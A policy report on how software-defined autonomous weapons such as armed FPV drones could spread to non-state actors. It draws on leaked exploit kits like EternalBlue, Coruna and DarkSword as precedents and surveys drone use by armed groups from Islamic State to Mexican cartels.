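# How lethal autonomous weapons spread when the weapon is mostly software

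## Weapons whose capability lies mostly in software

A software-defined weapon gets most of its capability from its code and AI models and uses ordinary hardware. Small armed drones are the main example. Shops sell the aircraft, and much of the difference between a hobbyist's drone and a weapon that finds its own targets is a set of computer files. A modern fighter jet also runs on a great deal of software, but a stolen copy of its code is of little use to anyone who lacks the jet.

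*Democratizing Harm* (Kreps, 2021), a Brookings Institution report, compares the spread of military AI with that of nuclear weapons and finds nuclear weapons easier to control. A nuclear weapons programme takes money, natural resources and scientific expertise on a scale that only a wealthy state can muster. AI needs far less capital, companies and universities do most of the development, and some of the algorithms are open source, so anyone can read and adapt them. The report concludes that outright bans on AI would be impractical. That may be true of the software, but a drone has other parts, and not all of them spread as easily as files.

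### One drone and its layers

Hobbyists race four-rotor drones that they fly from the ground through the drone's camera, so these are called first-person-view (FPV) drones. Soldiers often load the same type with an explosive and fly it into a target. A version that could find targets by itself would have roughly six layers.

| Layer | What it does | How someone gets another one |
|---|---|---|
| Airframe | Body, motors and camera | Makes or buys it |
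| Firmware | Built-in software that runs the device | Copies it |
| Onboard computer | Runs the vision model in flight | Buys it |
| Vision model | Picks out objects in the camera's pictures | Copies it |
| Communications link | Carries commands up and pictures down | Buys the radio, copies its software |
| Explosive | Does the damage | Makes, steals or smuggles it |

Firmware is the least familiar of these. It is the software built into a drone's flight controller, the small circuit that keeps the aircraft level and turns the pilot's commands into motor speeds. Manufacturers can also use firmware to set limits. Kreps's preferred remedy, restrictions that stop a commercial drone from flying in certain places, would be built into it.

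Firmware and the vision model cost almost nothing to copy, and the copies don't degrade. A thief can take a copy without removing the original, so the owner may not notice. The hardware has to be obtained again for each aircraft, which needs its own body, computer and radio, and a one-way weapon destroys all of these along with its explosive charge. A group with perfect copies of the software would still need a hundred sets of hardware and explosives to make a hundred one-way attacks. Airframes and radios are consumer goods. Onboard computers are also sold openly, but they contain chips that few companies can manufacture. Explosives have legitimate buyers in mining and construction, but governments were policing them long before drones became a concern.

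Software is easy to copy, but the copy may not work. Firmware for one flight controller may not run on another, and a vision model trained only on pictures of one landscape can fail in a different one.

### Models and weights

An AI model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. During training, developers run a very large number of examples through it, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers inside the program, called weights, until its answers are mostly right. A small model has a few million weights, and the largest have hundreds of billions or more. The computing needed for training can be very expensive, but the result is a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model.

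A developer's control over a model depends largely on where the file containing its weights is stored. The weights of a hosted model stay on the computers of the developer or another provider, and users reach the model only through that company's service, by typing into a website or sending requests over the internet. The company can refuse requests, keep records and close accounts. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run on their own equipment, where the developer can't monitor its use or take the file back. Theft can abruptly put a hosted model in a similar position, since a stolen file runs as well as a published one.

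Public discussion of "AI weapons" often confuses the small vision models that run on drones with models that can hold a conversation and write text. A drone's vision model takes in an image and outputs a label and a position, such as "vehicle, lower left", many times a second, on a computer light enough to fly. Closely related models count cars at junctions and find faces in phone cameras.

A large language model is a much bigger program whose training consisted largely of text, including computer code, and it produces text and code in return. The strongest ones run in data centres and would not fit on a small drone. Their place in this subject is the workshop: before any flight, a language model can help someone write, adapt or repair the drone's software, which makes up for skills that the person lacks. (Many language models now accept images as well, so the line is less clean than it was,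 but the difference in size and in use remains.)

A company that closes a user's account on its hosted language model cuts off a source of programming help but does not affect a vision model already loaded on an aircraft. Restricting the publication of vision models would limit the software available to run on aircraft but leave the programming help in place. It would also make work much harder for people who use vision models for ordinary tasks such as counting cars.

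### Where autonomy begins

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Most published definitions are similar. The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) both use nearly the same wording.

An FPV drone with a pilot does not meet the definition, because a person sees the target, chooses it and steers until impact, however far away the pilot is. A drone with terminal guidance does not meet it either. Terminal guidance is software that steers a weapon over the last stretch to a target, often one a person has chosen. The pilot marks a particular truck and the software holds the course, so the attack can continue if the radio fails on the way in. The American directive puts such drones in a separate category, semi-autonomous weapons,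 which attack only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

The drone becomes autonomous when the operator gives it a description instead of a specific target. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a legal paper from the University of Exeter, gives the example of an operator who tells a system to search an area for enemy vehicles that match certain parameters. Nobody has seen the vehicle it eventually strikes, but people did part of the selecting by writing the description. Sari therefore argues that target selection is never wholly automated, even in a truly autonomous weapon. On this view, the useful question about any system is how the operator and the machine divide the work of selecting targets.

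Some autonomous weapons are decades old. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy fits to ships, entered service in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it. It is autonomous by the plain definition because it searches for incoming threats, tracks them, fires and assesses the result without operator input during the engagement. But a gun like this stays with the ship, shoots mostly at missiles and aircraft, and works where there are few civilians. It is also large and expensive, and an armed group that copied its software could not use it without the hardware.

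Autonomous weapons also differ in how much human supervision they have. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023), a briefing for the US Congress, distinguishes weapons with the "human out of the loop" from those with the "human on the loop", where an operator can watch an attack and halt it. An operator can supervise a small drone only while the communications link works, so a drone that starts a flight under supervision may finish it without any.

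A weapon with terminal guidance and a fully autonomous one can use the same hardware, including the same camera and computer. The difference is whether a person or the software chose the target, so an inspector who looked only at the airframe could not tell which kind of weapon it was. Kreps's 2021 statement that nobody had yet deployed a fully autonomous drone to engage a target is out of date. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report in The Express Tribune, describes countries as already using weapons that select and strike targets on their own.

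### What hangs on the definition

States have no binding definition of an autonomous weapon, but they have a provisional one. On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (a 1980 treaty that restricts particular arms) adopted by consensus what its chair calls a working characterisation. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) reproduces the essential part, which describes weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by the system's operator, resulting in loss of life. The conference that followed in November did not agree to negotiate a treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

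The arguments over wording decide which drones would fall under any future rule. The hardest one concerned weapons that pursue a target a person has already picked. A sentence in the experts' text excludes such weapons, which would probably exempt most terminal guidance. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate, Ireland's delegate called the sentence a loophole, because an operator's judgement about a target becomes more out of date the longer and farther the weapon flies. A drone that closes on a marked truck for a few seconds and one that hunts for the same truck an hour later would both count as attacking a target that a person chose.

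Bangladesh worried that the phrase "specific group of targets" might let a machine choose freely among the members of a broad class. According to another automatic United Nations transcript, the chair later said on the record that the phrase means a grouping that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. If they name only a category and the system works out which objects belong to it, the system falls within the characterisation.

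The chair also recorded that the test is what a system can do. The group had considered proposals based on a weapon's purpose or primary function but did not adopt them. This matters most for software-defined weapons. Under a literal reading, a drone with an autonomous mode would be an autonomous weapon even if its owners never switched the mode on, and a software update could bring a whole fleet of piloted drones inside the definition at once, with no new hardware to count.

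It is also unclear which components count as part of the weapon. Earlier drafts, including the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), required them to be "functionally integrated". Sari, who also wrote the EJIL: Talk! post, thinks the newer wording, "operating together", is looser and could include a sensor or computer elsewhere on a network merely because it may feed information into an attack. The chair said the meaning was unchanged. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, read the drafts as excluding software that only advises human commanders on targets.

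The ICRC wanted the characterisation of autonomous weapons kept broad. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it warned that states and non-state armed groups may acquire, modify or misuse autonomous weapons that target people, and that criminals or terrorists might use them outside war.

### Transfer, leakage and re-creation

Capability can spread in three ways. In a transfer, the holder passes it on deliberately, as when a government arms an allied militia or a company sells to a customer. In leakage, an existing tool gets out of its holder's control through theft, unauthorised sale, publication or capture. For example, an employee might copy the files and sell them, or an enemy might recover a downed drone and read its files. In re-creation, someone builds an equivalent tool without a copy of the original.

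Kreps described the routes open to armed groups similarly. They can buy what the commercial sector has already made cheap, but they must steal AI that militaries developed or build a relationship with one of its main producers. Kreps hardly discussed groups re-creating the software themselves, which is understandable for 2021, when writing it still took a skilled programmer a good deal of time. Language models that write code have since made this less true.

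A holder can reduce leakage by guarding the files and watching the staff who have access to them. These precautions do not stop others from re-creating the software without access to the original. Merely learning that a weapon works may help other developers, since they then know the effort is worthwhile.

These routes provide access to a tool, but adoption means using it regularly and effectively. A group that has one drone with working software has access, but to adopt the weapon it also needs people who can maintain it, a supply of replacements, and a way to change the software when an opponent finds a defence. *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?*, an older Air University article, gives two reasons why civilian AI converts poorly to military use. Military use requires data specific to the task, and civilian AI usually lacks the robustness and resistance to interference that fighting demands.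 Better and cheaper vision models have probably reduced the data problem since then, but interference is harder to dismiss because it comes from an enemy who adapts.

The early record of armed drones shows that wide access to a technology does not guarantee wide use. Kreps cites an open-source study that counted 440 attacks in which non-state actors used armed drones, nearly all of them between August 2016 and March 2020. Of these, 433 took place in the Middle East and North Africa, although shops in much of the world were selling suitable aircraft. The region had several wars under way, and a count from public reports will miss some cases, so the figures cannot show whether groups elsewhere lacked the ability or the motive.

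### Who the non-state actors are

A non-state actor is an armed group, criminal organisation, company or individual that is not part of a government. The category is wide enough to be misleading. Kreps notes that the term sometimes includes media organisations and relief agencies, but limits the discussion to those who might do harm, from lone individuals to insurgencies and paramilitary groups. These actors differ greatly in what they can do with the same set of files.

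An insurgent movement that governs territory can tax, recruit and run workshops, much as a small state can, and it fights often enough to learn from failure. In 2017, while it held cities in Iraq and Syria, Islamic State used a drone to drop an explosive on a residential complex in Iraq, injuring three people. Such a movement can fully adopt a weapon, and it may have a foreign sponsor willing to transfer one.

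A drug cartel has money and smuggling routes, which help it get the parts of a weapon that can't be copied. It can also hire experts. But its reasons for violence are narrower, and a human pilot who can pick out the right car may suit it better than software that recognises cars in general. A cartel would need some other reason to choose autonomy, perhaps resistance to jamming or fewer people who could later testify.

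The freelance developer writes targeting software for pay, out of curiosity or for a cause, perhaps publishes it, and may have no wish to attack anyone. The developer never handles an explosive, so controls on the physical layers do not apply. A single upload can supply every other actor on the list.

A lone attacker has no workshop, colleagues or supply line, and so is poorly equipped for nearly everything that adopting a weapon requires. Free software and help from a language model make up for some of the missing skill, but they don't provide an explosive. However, someone planning a single attack doesn't need a weapon that works week after week, as an army does.

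## Hacking tools that leaked and were reused

Leaked hacking tools are the closest precedent for leaked weapons software, because they consist entirely of files. Such a tool is built around an exploit, code that uses a flaw in other software to gain access or control. An exploit is most valuable while it is a zero-day, meaning the maker of the flawed software doesn't yet know about the flaw. Once the maker finds out, it can issue a patch, an update that fixes the flaw on every device that installs it. Governments build and buy exploits for spying, and several of their tools have ended up with rival states and criminals.

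### EternalBlue and the attacks of 2017

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers announced online that it had hacking tools from the National Security Agency (NSA), America's main electronic spying agency, and offered to auction them. Bidders showed little interest, and over the following months the group gave much of the material away. On 14 April 2017 it published a batch that included EternalBlue, an exploit for Microsoft Windows. Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were or how they obtained the files.

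The Washington Post later reported that the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years and told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning of the theft. Microsoft issued a patch on 14 March, a month before EternalBlue was published, so computers with up-to-date Windows were already protected from it. But hospitals, factories and government offices often update slowly, because an update can disrupt other software they depend on.

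Criminals seem to have been the first to use the leaked tools. The security company Proofpoint found a little-noticed campaign that used EternalBlue to hijack computers for mining cryptocurrency and may have begun as early as 24 April. WannaCry, which appeared on 12 May, was ransomware, software that locks a victim's files and demands payment. It could spread between unpatched computers without anyone clicking on anything. Within days it had reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of the National Health Service trusts in England. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, stopped the main wave on the first day after finding what amounted to an off switch in the code. Estimates of the damage run from hundreds of millions of dollars to about $4 billion, although the attackers collected only around $140,000 in ransom. In December 2017 the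 United States and Britain blamed North Korea.

NotPetya followed on 27 June. It resembled ransomware, but victims could not recover their files even if they paid. The attackers hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread from there through the networks of multinational companies such as the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck. A White House estimate put the damage at about $10 billion. In February 2018 the United States, Britain and several allies blamed the Russian military. Besides the leaked EternalBlue, NotPetya spread using passwords it collected from infected machines, so it would probably have done a great deal of harm without the leak.

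Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military. The comparison understates the problem in that a missile can be fired only once, whereas North Korea, Russia and an unknown number of criminals all used EternalBlue within about ten weeks.

### Coruna

Nine years later something similar happened to iPhones. A modern phone has several layers of defence, so an attacker usually needs a chain of exploits, each getting past one layer. *Coruna* (2026), published by Google Threat Intelligence Group on 3 March, describes a kit of that name with five complete chains and 23 exploits. The kit covered versions of iOS, the iPhone's operating system, released from September 2019 to December 2023.

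Google's researchers saw three users of the kit during 2025. In February, a customer of an unnamed surveillance company used parts of it against selected targets. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group used the same exploits on many hacked Ukrainian websites to attack only selected iPhone users in a particular area. By December, a criminal group operating from China had put the whole kit on many fake finance and cryptocurrency websites, which attacked any vulnerable iPhone that visited.

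The criminals changed what the kit did after it gained control of a phone. Their software searched for cryptocurrency wallets and banking details, which surveillance companies' customers rarely want. It contained log messages in Chinese, and Google's researchers thought a language model might have written some of its comments. The exploits came with extensive notes in native English. The criminals probably could not have written those exploits, but they only had to add a program for stealing money, which is much easier.

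Apple fixed the first Coruna flaw that Google's researchers identified in January 2024, thirteen months before the researchers saw anyone exploit it. Google Threat Intelligence Group inferred that there was an active market for "second hand" zero-day exploits. The exploits were no longer zero-days by the time the researchers saw them, but they still worked because many people had not updated their phones.

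iVerify, a company that sells phone security, estimated that Coruna had affected at least 42,000 devices, as CyberScoop's *Possible U.S.-developed exploits linked to first known ‘mass’ iOS attack* recorded. Rocky Cole, one of its founders, called the case a potential "EternalBlue moment". The estimate covers only the criminal version of the kit. According to press coverage quoted in Briefly's *A Possible US Government iPhone-Hacking Toolkit*, iVerify reached it with help from a partner that could see internet traffic, by counting connections to a server that the criminals used to control infected phones. The method gives a rough size for the campaign but does not confirm 42,000 individual infections, still less 42,000 thefts.

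Nobody has shown publicly how the kit changed hands, and Google Threat Intelligence Group called this "unclear". iVerify's *Coruna Executive Summary* (2026), however, attributes the kit to the United States and says it was later leaked or stolen, then resold. Its evidence includes the quality of the code and in-jokes that reminded Cole of American defence contractors. According to a TechCrunch report relayed by The Hacker News, two former employees of Trenchant, a hacking-tools unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris, said that Trenchant had probably designed the kit. If they are right, it was meant for an American agency or ally and must have been sold or stolen at least once since.

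### The theft at Trenchant

The best-documented leak of such tools also involves Trenchant. Peter Williams, an Australian, had worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, his country's electronic spying agency, before joining one of the firms that became Trenchant. Trenchant sells only to the US government and its allies, but between April 2022 and June 2025 Williams sold at least eight of its exploits or exploit components to Operation Zero, a Russian broker. Operation Zero claims to resell to buyers outside NATO, including the Russian government (Uren, 2025, *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*).

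According to court documents described in Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*, Williams had legitimate access and copied the files from a network with no internet connection. The company discovered the loss only in October 2024, two and a half years after the first sale, when it learned that a foreign broker was offering one of its components. It then had Williams oversee the person who ran the internal inquiry, which found no break-in. In early 2025 Williams suspended another employee. The company later fired that employee, who says he was a scapegoat. Williams signed one more contract in June 2025, days before the FBI interviewed him about the theft.

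Published figures for Williams's proceeds differ because some include money he may not have received. His contracts were worth more than $4 million in total. Court documents record upfront cryptocurrency payments worth over $1.3 million and do not state how much of the rest he collected. The broker paid part of each price once it had confirmed that the code worked, and owed more only if the code kept working, sometimes with paid support from Williams. In the last deal, $300,000 of the $500,000 price came first. The published figure of $35 million is an estimate of Trenchant's loss.

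In February 2026 a US court sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison, according to CyberScoop's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months in prison for selling zero-day exploits*. On the same day the US Treasury sanctioned Operation Zero, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk and several associates. One associate ran a second exploit brokerage in the United Arab Emirates and Uzbekistan, and another was a suspected member of a ransomware gang. Officials said Operation Zero had resold some of the tools to at least one unauthorised user, whom they did not name. Williams had also noticed a South Korean broker using code he had written and sold to the Russians, but he kept selling.

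Smalley (2026), in *Cybercriminals are increasingly infecting regular people with spyware*, writes that Coruna "has been directly tied" to Williams. This claim is stronger than the public evidence supports. Prosecutors did not name the exploits Williams sold, and The Hacker News described the route from Williams through Operation Zero to Coruna's later users only as a possibility. The dates are consistent with a link, since Google's researchers first saw Coruna while Williams was still selling exploits, but many other people were also trading exploits then.

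### DarkSword

Two weeks after the Coruna report, Google Threat Intelligence Group published *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026), which described another iPhone tool that already had several users. DarkSword chained together exploits for six flaws and worked on versions of iOS released in 2025. The first known user attacked people in Saudi Arabia in early November 2025 through a website made to look like Snapchat. Later that month the researchers saw DarkSword used in Turkey and linked the activity to PARS Defense, a Turkish surveillance company. A different PARS Defense customer used it in Malaysia in January 2026. From December 2025 the suspected Russian group that had used Coruna also used DarkSword to attack visitors to Ukrainian websites.

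The versions differed in quality. The one used in Saudi Arabia made mistakes in matching exploits to phones and did not account for an iOS release that was already two months old. Google's researchers concluded that someone had written that part months before the attackers obtained or deployed it. PARS Defense's version handled the same step correctly and hid its workings better. A tool can therefore spread quickly among several groups even when some of them understand it poorly.

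A version of DarkSword appeared on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, within a week of the March disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *An Instagram ad was all it took*). On 26 March, eight days after Google's researchers published their findings, Proofpoint saw a second Russian group send a burst of emails pretending to come from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. The group had not previously targeted Apple devices, according to Security Affairs' *Russia-linked APT TA446 uses DarkSword exploit to target iPhone users*. Proofpoint believed the group had picked up DarkSword from the leak and was using it opportunistically against a broader set of targets than before, according to SecurityWeek, although the researchers did not find every component of the kit on the group's server.

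By the end of July at least seven or eight independent groups were using DarkSword, according to the internet-scanning company Censys. Antipov (2026) reported the count for a Russian security news site in *Код взлома айфонов, случайно попавший на GitHub, уже используют семь-восемь независимых групп хакеров*. Censys compared code from a hundred websites and found that the modules for stealing data were identical byte for byte. Nearly half of the sites had copied files but no working exploit, so they could not attack anyone.

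Other criminals did much better by adding a skill of their own. Roshan and Stein (2026), in *MoldyRoost*, followed an operation that bought online advertisements to lead iPhone owners to pages carrying Coruna and DarkSword. Between May and November 2026 they connected the operation to more than 480 advertising domains and found that it had targeted over 47 countries. The operators were skilled at advertising but had not written the exploit kits. In November a separate group hijacked scripts on the websites of 178 organisations and used the same two kits.

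Starks (2026) reports in *Spyware attacks trend toward hitting just about anyone* that about three-quarters of the infections iVerify detected in 2026 involved criminals. Apple's spyware warnings went to people including the children of a bus driver in Ottawa and a limousine driver in Australia, although those warnings did not concern Coruna or DarkSword. iVerify sells protection against these attacks, and its free users choose to have their phones checked, so its share of criminal cases may not hold for iPhones in general. But separate findings by Google, Censys and the advertising researchers point in the same direction.

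### What the cases have in common

| Tool | Holder | How it escaped | First known reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| EternalBlue | NSA | Theft, then free publication | Within about ten days to four weeks of publication |
| Coruna | Unconfirmed, possibly an American contractor | Unknown, probably resale | A new type of user every few months |
| DarkSword | Unknown developer, then several vendors and states | Sharing or sale, then free publication | Within about a week of publication |
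| Trenchant's tools | American contractor | Sale by an insider | Not public |

Hacking tools spread fastest when they are published. Brokers sell to a limited number of buyers and have a reason to keep an exploit scarce, because wide use makes the software's maker more likely to discover it. Once the files are free, nobody profits from keeping them scarce. That may explain why Coruna took about ten months to get from a surveillance customer to criminals, while a new Russian group was apparently using DarkSword within days of its appearance on GitHub.

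Reusing a leaked hacking tool takes far less skill than creating one, but it does take some. The people behind WannaCry still had to attach an exploit to ransomware and make the combination spread, and some DarkSword websites lacked a working exploit, which shows how copying can fail. An exploit is easier to reuse than drone software because it is nearly a complete weapon. It runs on the victim's own computer or phone, whereas drone software needs a drone.

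Patches, rather than arrests or sanctions, ended these tools' usefulness, but they took effect unevenly. Apple had fixed every flaw that DarkSword used by the time it released iOS 26.3, but up to a quarter of all iPhones were still running the older iOS 18 in March 2026, according to CyberScoop's *DarkSword’s GitHub leak threatens to turn elite iPhone hacking into a tool*. Some owners had not updated because they disliked the new version's look or its built-in AI. Apple then took the unusual step of issuing security updates for iOS 18 (Infosecurity Magazine, *Apple Expands iOS 18 Security Updates Amid DarkSword Threat*). Microsoft had similarly patched the long-retired Windows XP in 2017, a day after WannaCry began. In September 2026 the Ukrainian government still listed DarkSword among the tools in use against its people, according to Antoniuk (2026), *Mobile malware warning from Ukrainian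 researchers includes iPhone exploit kit*.

After a patch, attackers can keep a kit's delivery system and theft software and replace only the exploits that no longer work. Roshan and Stein found that the advertising operation's code had a separate branch for phones already patched against DarkSword. The branch reused part of DarkSword and was meant to load newer exploits, though at least one file it needed was missing from the copy they found.

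### Finding the same flaw twice

Two hacking tools can attack the same flaw without one being a stolen copy of the other, and outsiders often see the shared flaw long before they can tell whether the tools are related. Two of Coruna's exploits target flaws also used in Operation Triangulation, a campaign against iPhones that the Russian security company Kaspersky discovered in 2023 and that Russia blamed on the NSA. Kaspersky told The Hacker News that it had seen no evidence of copied code, and that working code for both flaws was already public, so a capable group could have written its own exploits. SecurityWeek later, in a headline, called Coruna a likely update of Triangulation, which would make a shared origin the better explanation.

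In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese group had been using variants of the NSA's tools since March 2016, more than a year before the Shadow Brokers made EternalBlue public. Symantec thought the group might have built them by observing an American attack and working backwards from the recorded network traffic. If so, the group did not need the original files, because using a hacking tool exposes at least part of it to the target.

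In 2017, two research teams estimated how often separate parties find the same software flaw. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private group had held over 14 years. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, they estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of a stockpile's flaws within a year. An exploit and its underlying flaw lasted almost seven years on average before becoming public. In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied more than 4,300 reported flaws in browsers, Android and other widely used software, and estimated a rediscovery rate of 15% to 20% a year.

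The gap matters to a government deciding whether to keep a flaw secret. The NSA reportedly kept EternalBlue for about five years. If the rates stayed constant, the chance that somebody else would find a flaw in that time would be about 25% at RAND's rate and between 56% and 67% at the higher rates. Neither dataset settles which rate is right. Many reported bugs are easy to find, and people competing for the same rewards often find the same ones, which would push the second estimate up. RAND's exploits came from skilled specialists who may look where others don't, which would push its estimate down. Both studies also predate AI models that can search for flaws, so the true rates are probably higher now.

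### What the remedies achieved

Disclosure by governments or researchers to software makers has the best record against leaked tools, because the resulting patch protects updated devices even from copies of the exploit that nobody can trace. Google's researchers reported the DarkSword flaws to Apple in late 2025, and people with current software were already safe when the files reached GitHub. In the United States, officials from several agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to weigh the value of keeping a flaw secret against the risk to the public. The process existed while the NSA kept EternalBlue, but it did not lead the agency to warn Microsoft before the theft. The government published the rules in November 2017 and later said it had disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, but it did not say how many it had kept secret. The rules also allow agreements that forbid disclosure,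 so tools that an agency buys from a contractor may escape review.

Some disclosure rules let a government learn of software flaws first and choose which ones to exploit before they are patched. China has required researchers and companies to report flaws to the authorities since 2021, and Uren described a Russian bill that would make researchers report them to the FSB, the country's security service.

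Export controls have had little measurable effect. In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, about forty states that coordinate controls on arms and sensitive technology, agreed to require export licences for systems that create or control "intrusion software". Security researchers objected that a draft American rule would also restrict defensive work, such as sharing details of a flaw with a colleague abroad. Members narrowed the wording in 2017, and the American rule took effect only in 2022. Each member decides which licences to grant. Russia and Turkey are both members, yet a Russian broker bought Trenchant's tools and a Turkish company's customers used DarkSword. In 2016 Italy withdrew a general export licence from the spyware company Hacking Team, but Uren's newsletter links Hacking Team's successor to hacking in Russia and Belarus.

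Sanctions and prosecutions target people, and they come late. Williams will spend years in prison, which may deter other insiders, and his case exposed a network of brokers. But Operation Zero already had the files, its owner is Russian, and the sanctions could not undo its resales. The United States put trade restrictions on NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware, in November 2021. Five years later, commercial spyware such as Pegasus still accounted for about a quarter of the infections that iVerify detected, according to Smalley.

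Uren argues against restricting private companies like Trenchant that sell to responsible customers. He writes that police forces and smaller agencies need exploits but cannot all build their own, and that the NSA has good reason not to lend them its best ones. He expects governments to demand stricter checks on staff instead. Such checks would address insider theft like Williams's, but he was a former intelligence officer at a defence contractor that presumably already had strict security, and the company put him in charge of investigating his own thefts.

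Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to limit the misuse of commercial hacking tools. In April 2025 more than twenty states backed a voluntary code of practice on how governments should buy, use and oversee them. Google takes part. After that, Coruna reached its Russian and Chinese users, and DarkSword reached several vendors and states. The code is new and voluntary, so it would be unfair to blame it for not stopping them, but it has no enforcement, and the brokers who moved these tools have no reason to sign. In autumn 2026 the participants were approaching final negotiations on guidelines for using commercial hacking tools, according to a CyberScoop item accompanying Starks's report. Shortly before, Apple had sent spyware warnings to people in 99 countries.

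## Drones modified in recent wars

Hundreds of armed groups have attacked with drones in the past five years, even though an armed drone can't be copied like a hacking tool. Human pilots flew nearly all the drones in this history, using software that came with the aircraft or that hobbyists already shared. Parts and skills spread from war to war, along with proof that the method worked.

### From shop drones to mass production

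Hezbollah, the Iran-backed Lebanese armed movement, was the first insurgent group known to run a drone programme. It flew Iranian-made drones over Israel for surveillance as early as 2004, according to *The ungoverned sky*, a Lowy Institute policy brief (Paterson and Khalil, 2026).

Islamic State, which had no government behind it, used quadcopters, the four-rotor drones that shops sell to photographers. At first it used them for scouting, including before it captured a Syrian air base in 2014. In October 2016 Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq brought down a small drone, and an explosive hidden inside killed two of them. These were the first widely reported deaths from one of the group's drones. Don Rassler of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center estimated that by early 2017 the group was carrying out between 60 and more than 100 drone bombings a month. It filmed many of them for propaganda,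 so its successes are better documented than its misses. *On the Horizon*, an article from the same centre, recounts how other groups then refined these methods.

The Houthis, who control much of north-western Yemen, relied on Iran and mostly used purpose-built aircraft. In March 2017 Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons, reported that the Houthis were crashing Iranian-designed drones into the radars of Saudi-led air defences. *Ten Lessons from the Russia-Ukraine War* (Schori Liang, 2025) reports that a Houthi drone flew more than 2,600 kilometres in about 16 hours and struck Tel Aviv in July 2024.

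After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, improvised drone-making grew into an industry. Both armies used consumer quadcopters to find targets and drop grenades, and by 2024 FPV drones had become the war's characteristic weapon. Schori Liang writes that in 2023 Ukrainian high-school students were assembling drones from Chinese components for about $350 each. The Ukrainian defence ministry had supplied its forces with about 1.2 million drones by 2024. *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel* (Lyammouri and Milnes, 2026), a paper from a Moroccan think tank, gives an estimate of 2.2 million drones produced that year. Supply and production are different measures, but either figure is far beyond what any armed group has managed.

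### The groups that followed

Drones were the only aircraft available to the people in Myanmar who took up arms after the military coup of February 2021. They adapted models made for photography and farming and later assembled their own from commercial parts, according to ACLED (Armed Conflict Location & Event Data), an organisation that logs political violence worldwide. Schori Liang cites the Centre for Information Resilience, which found 1,400 online videos of the fighters' drone flights from October 2021 to June 2023. The resistance turned to larger drones, some carrying mortar bombs, in early 2023, according to Narang (2025), an Indian brigadier. Arnold (2026) ranks Myanmar's drone war as the most intensive after Ukraine's.

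Four armed groups in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, and around Lake Chad took up armed drones within 28 months. Lyammouri and Milnes date the first strike to September 2023, when Jama'at Nusrat al-Islam wal-Muslimin (JNIM), an al-Qaeda affiliate, dropped explosives on a militia camp in central Mali. Tuareg separatists followed in July 2024, and the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), which they formed that November, soon became more skilled than JNIM. Islamic State's West African branch made its first documented drone attack in December 2024. Islamic State's Sahel branch followed in January 2026, when it assaulted the main air base in Niamey, Niger's capital, though sources disagree about whether its drones struck anything or only watched. Lyammouri and Milnes collected 245 incidents in seven countries between September 2023 and early July 2026.

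Hezbollah adopted cheap FPV drones late, after decades of investing in rockets and missiles. The Institute for the Study of War's *Hezbollah's Pivot to FPV Drones Requires Israeli Overmatch* (2026) dates the group's first use of them to June 2024 and its first use at scale to March 2026. The report attributes the change to Hezbollah's failures against Israel in 2024 and the fall of the Syrian government that December, which closed the group's main smuggling route. It estimates that Hezbollah has at least 90 drone operators in southern Lebanon. Israeli officials put the number at 100 in Long War Journal's *Israeli forces face challenges as Hezbollah ramps up use of FPV drones* (2026).

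Mexican criminal groups began using drones for surveillance more than a decade ago and have attacked with them since at least 2020, according to Brookings' *How Mexican cartels are using drones now and in the future*. ABC News' *Mexican army acknowledges some of its soldiers have been killed* cites official figures of no drone-carried bombs before 2020 and at least 260 in 2023. The 2023 figure is probably too low, since people in parts of Michoacán state describe near-daily attacks. In Colombia, ACLED recorded a single drone attack in 2023. The Guardian (2026) reported that almost every major armed group there was probably using drones by 2025.

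Away from wars and cartel territory, most known plots have ended in arrests. In 2011 the FBI arrested an American who planned to fly drones carrying explosives into the Pentagon and the Capitol. British police arrested a PhD student in 2023 for 3D-printing attack drones for Islamic State, and in 2024 and 2025 authorities in the United States, Belgium and Australia stopped further plots. Paterson and Khalil also list two assassination attempts that were carried out, against Venezuela's president in 2018 and Iraq's prime minister in 2021. Both targets survived. A deadly drone attack in a peaceful city would be hard to hide, so such attacks probably are rare.

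### What the counts measure

ACLED's *What's driving conflict today* (2025) counts 469 non-state groups that had attacked with a drone at least once in five years. Of these, 58 did so for the first time in 2025, and groups used drones in at least 17 countries that year. Because a single attack puts a group on the list, the total measures how far access has spread but is a poor measure of adoption. The many local militias in Myanmar's resistance probably account for a good part of the total.

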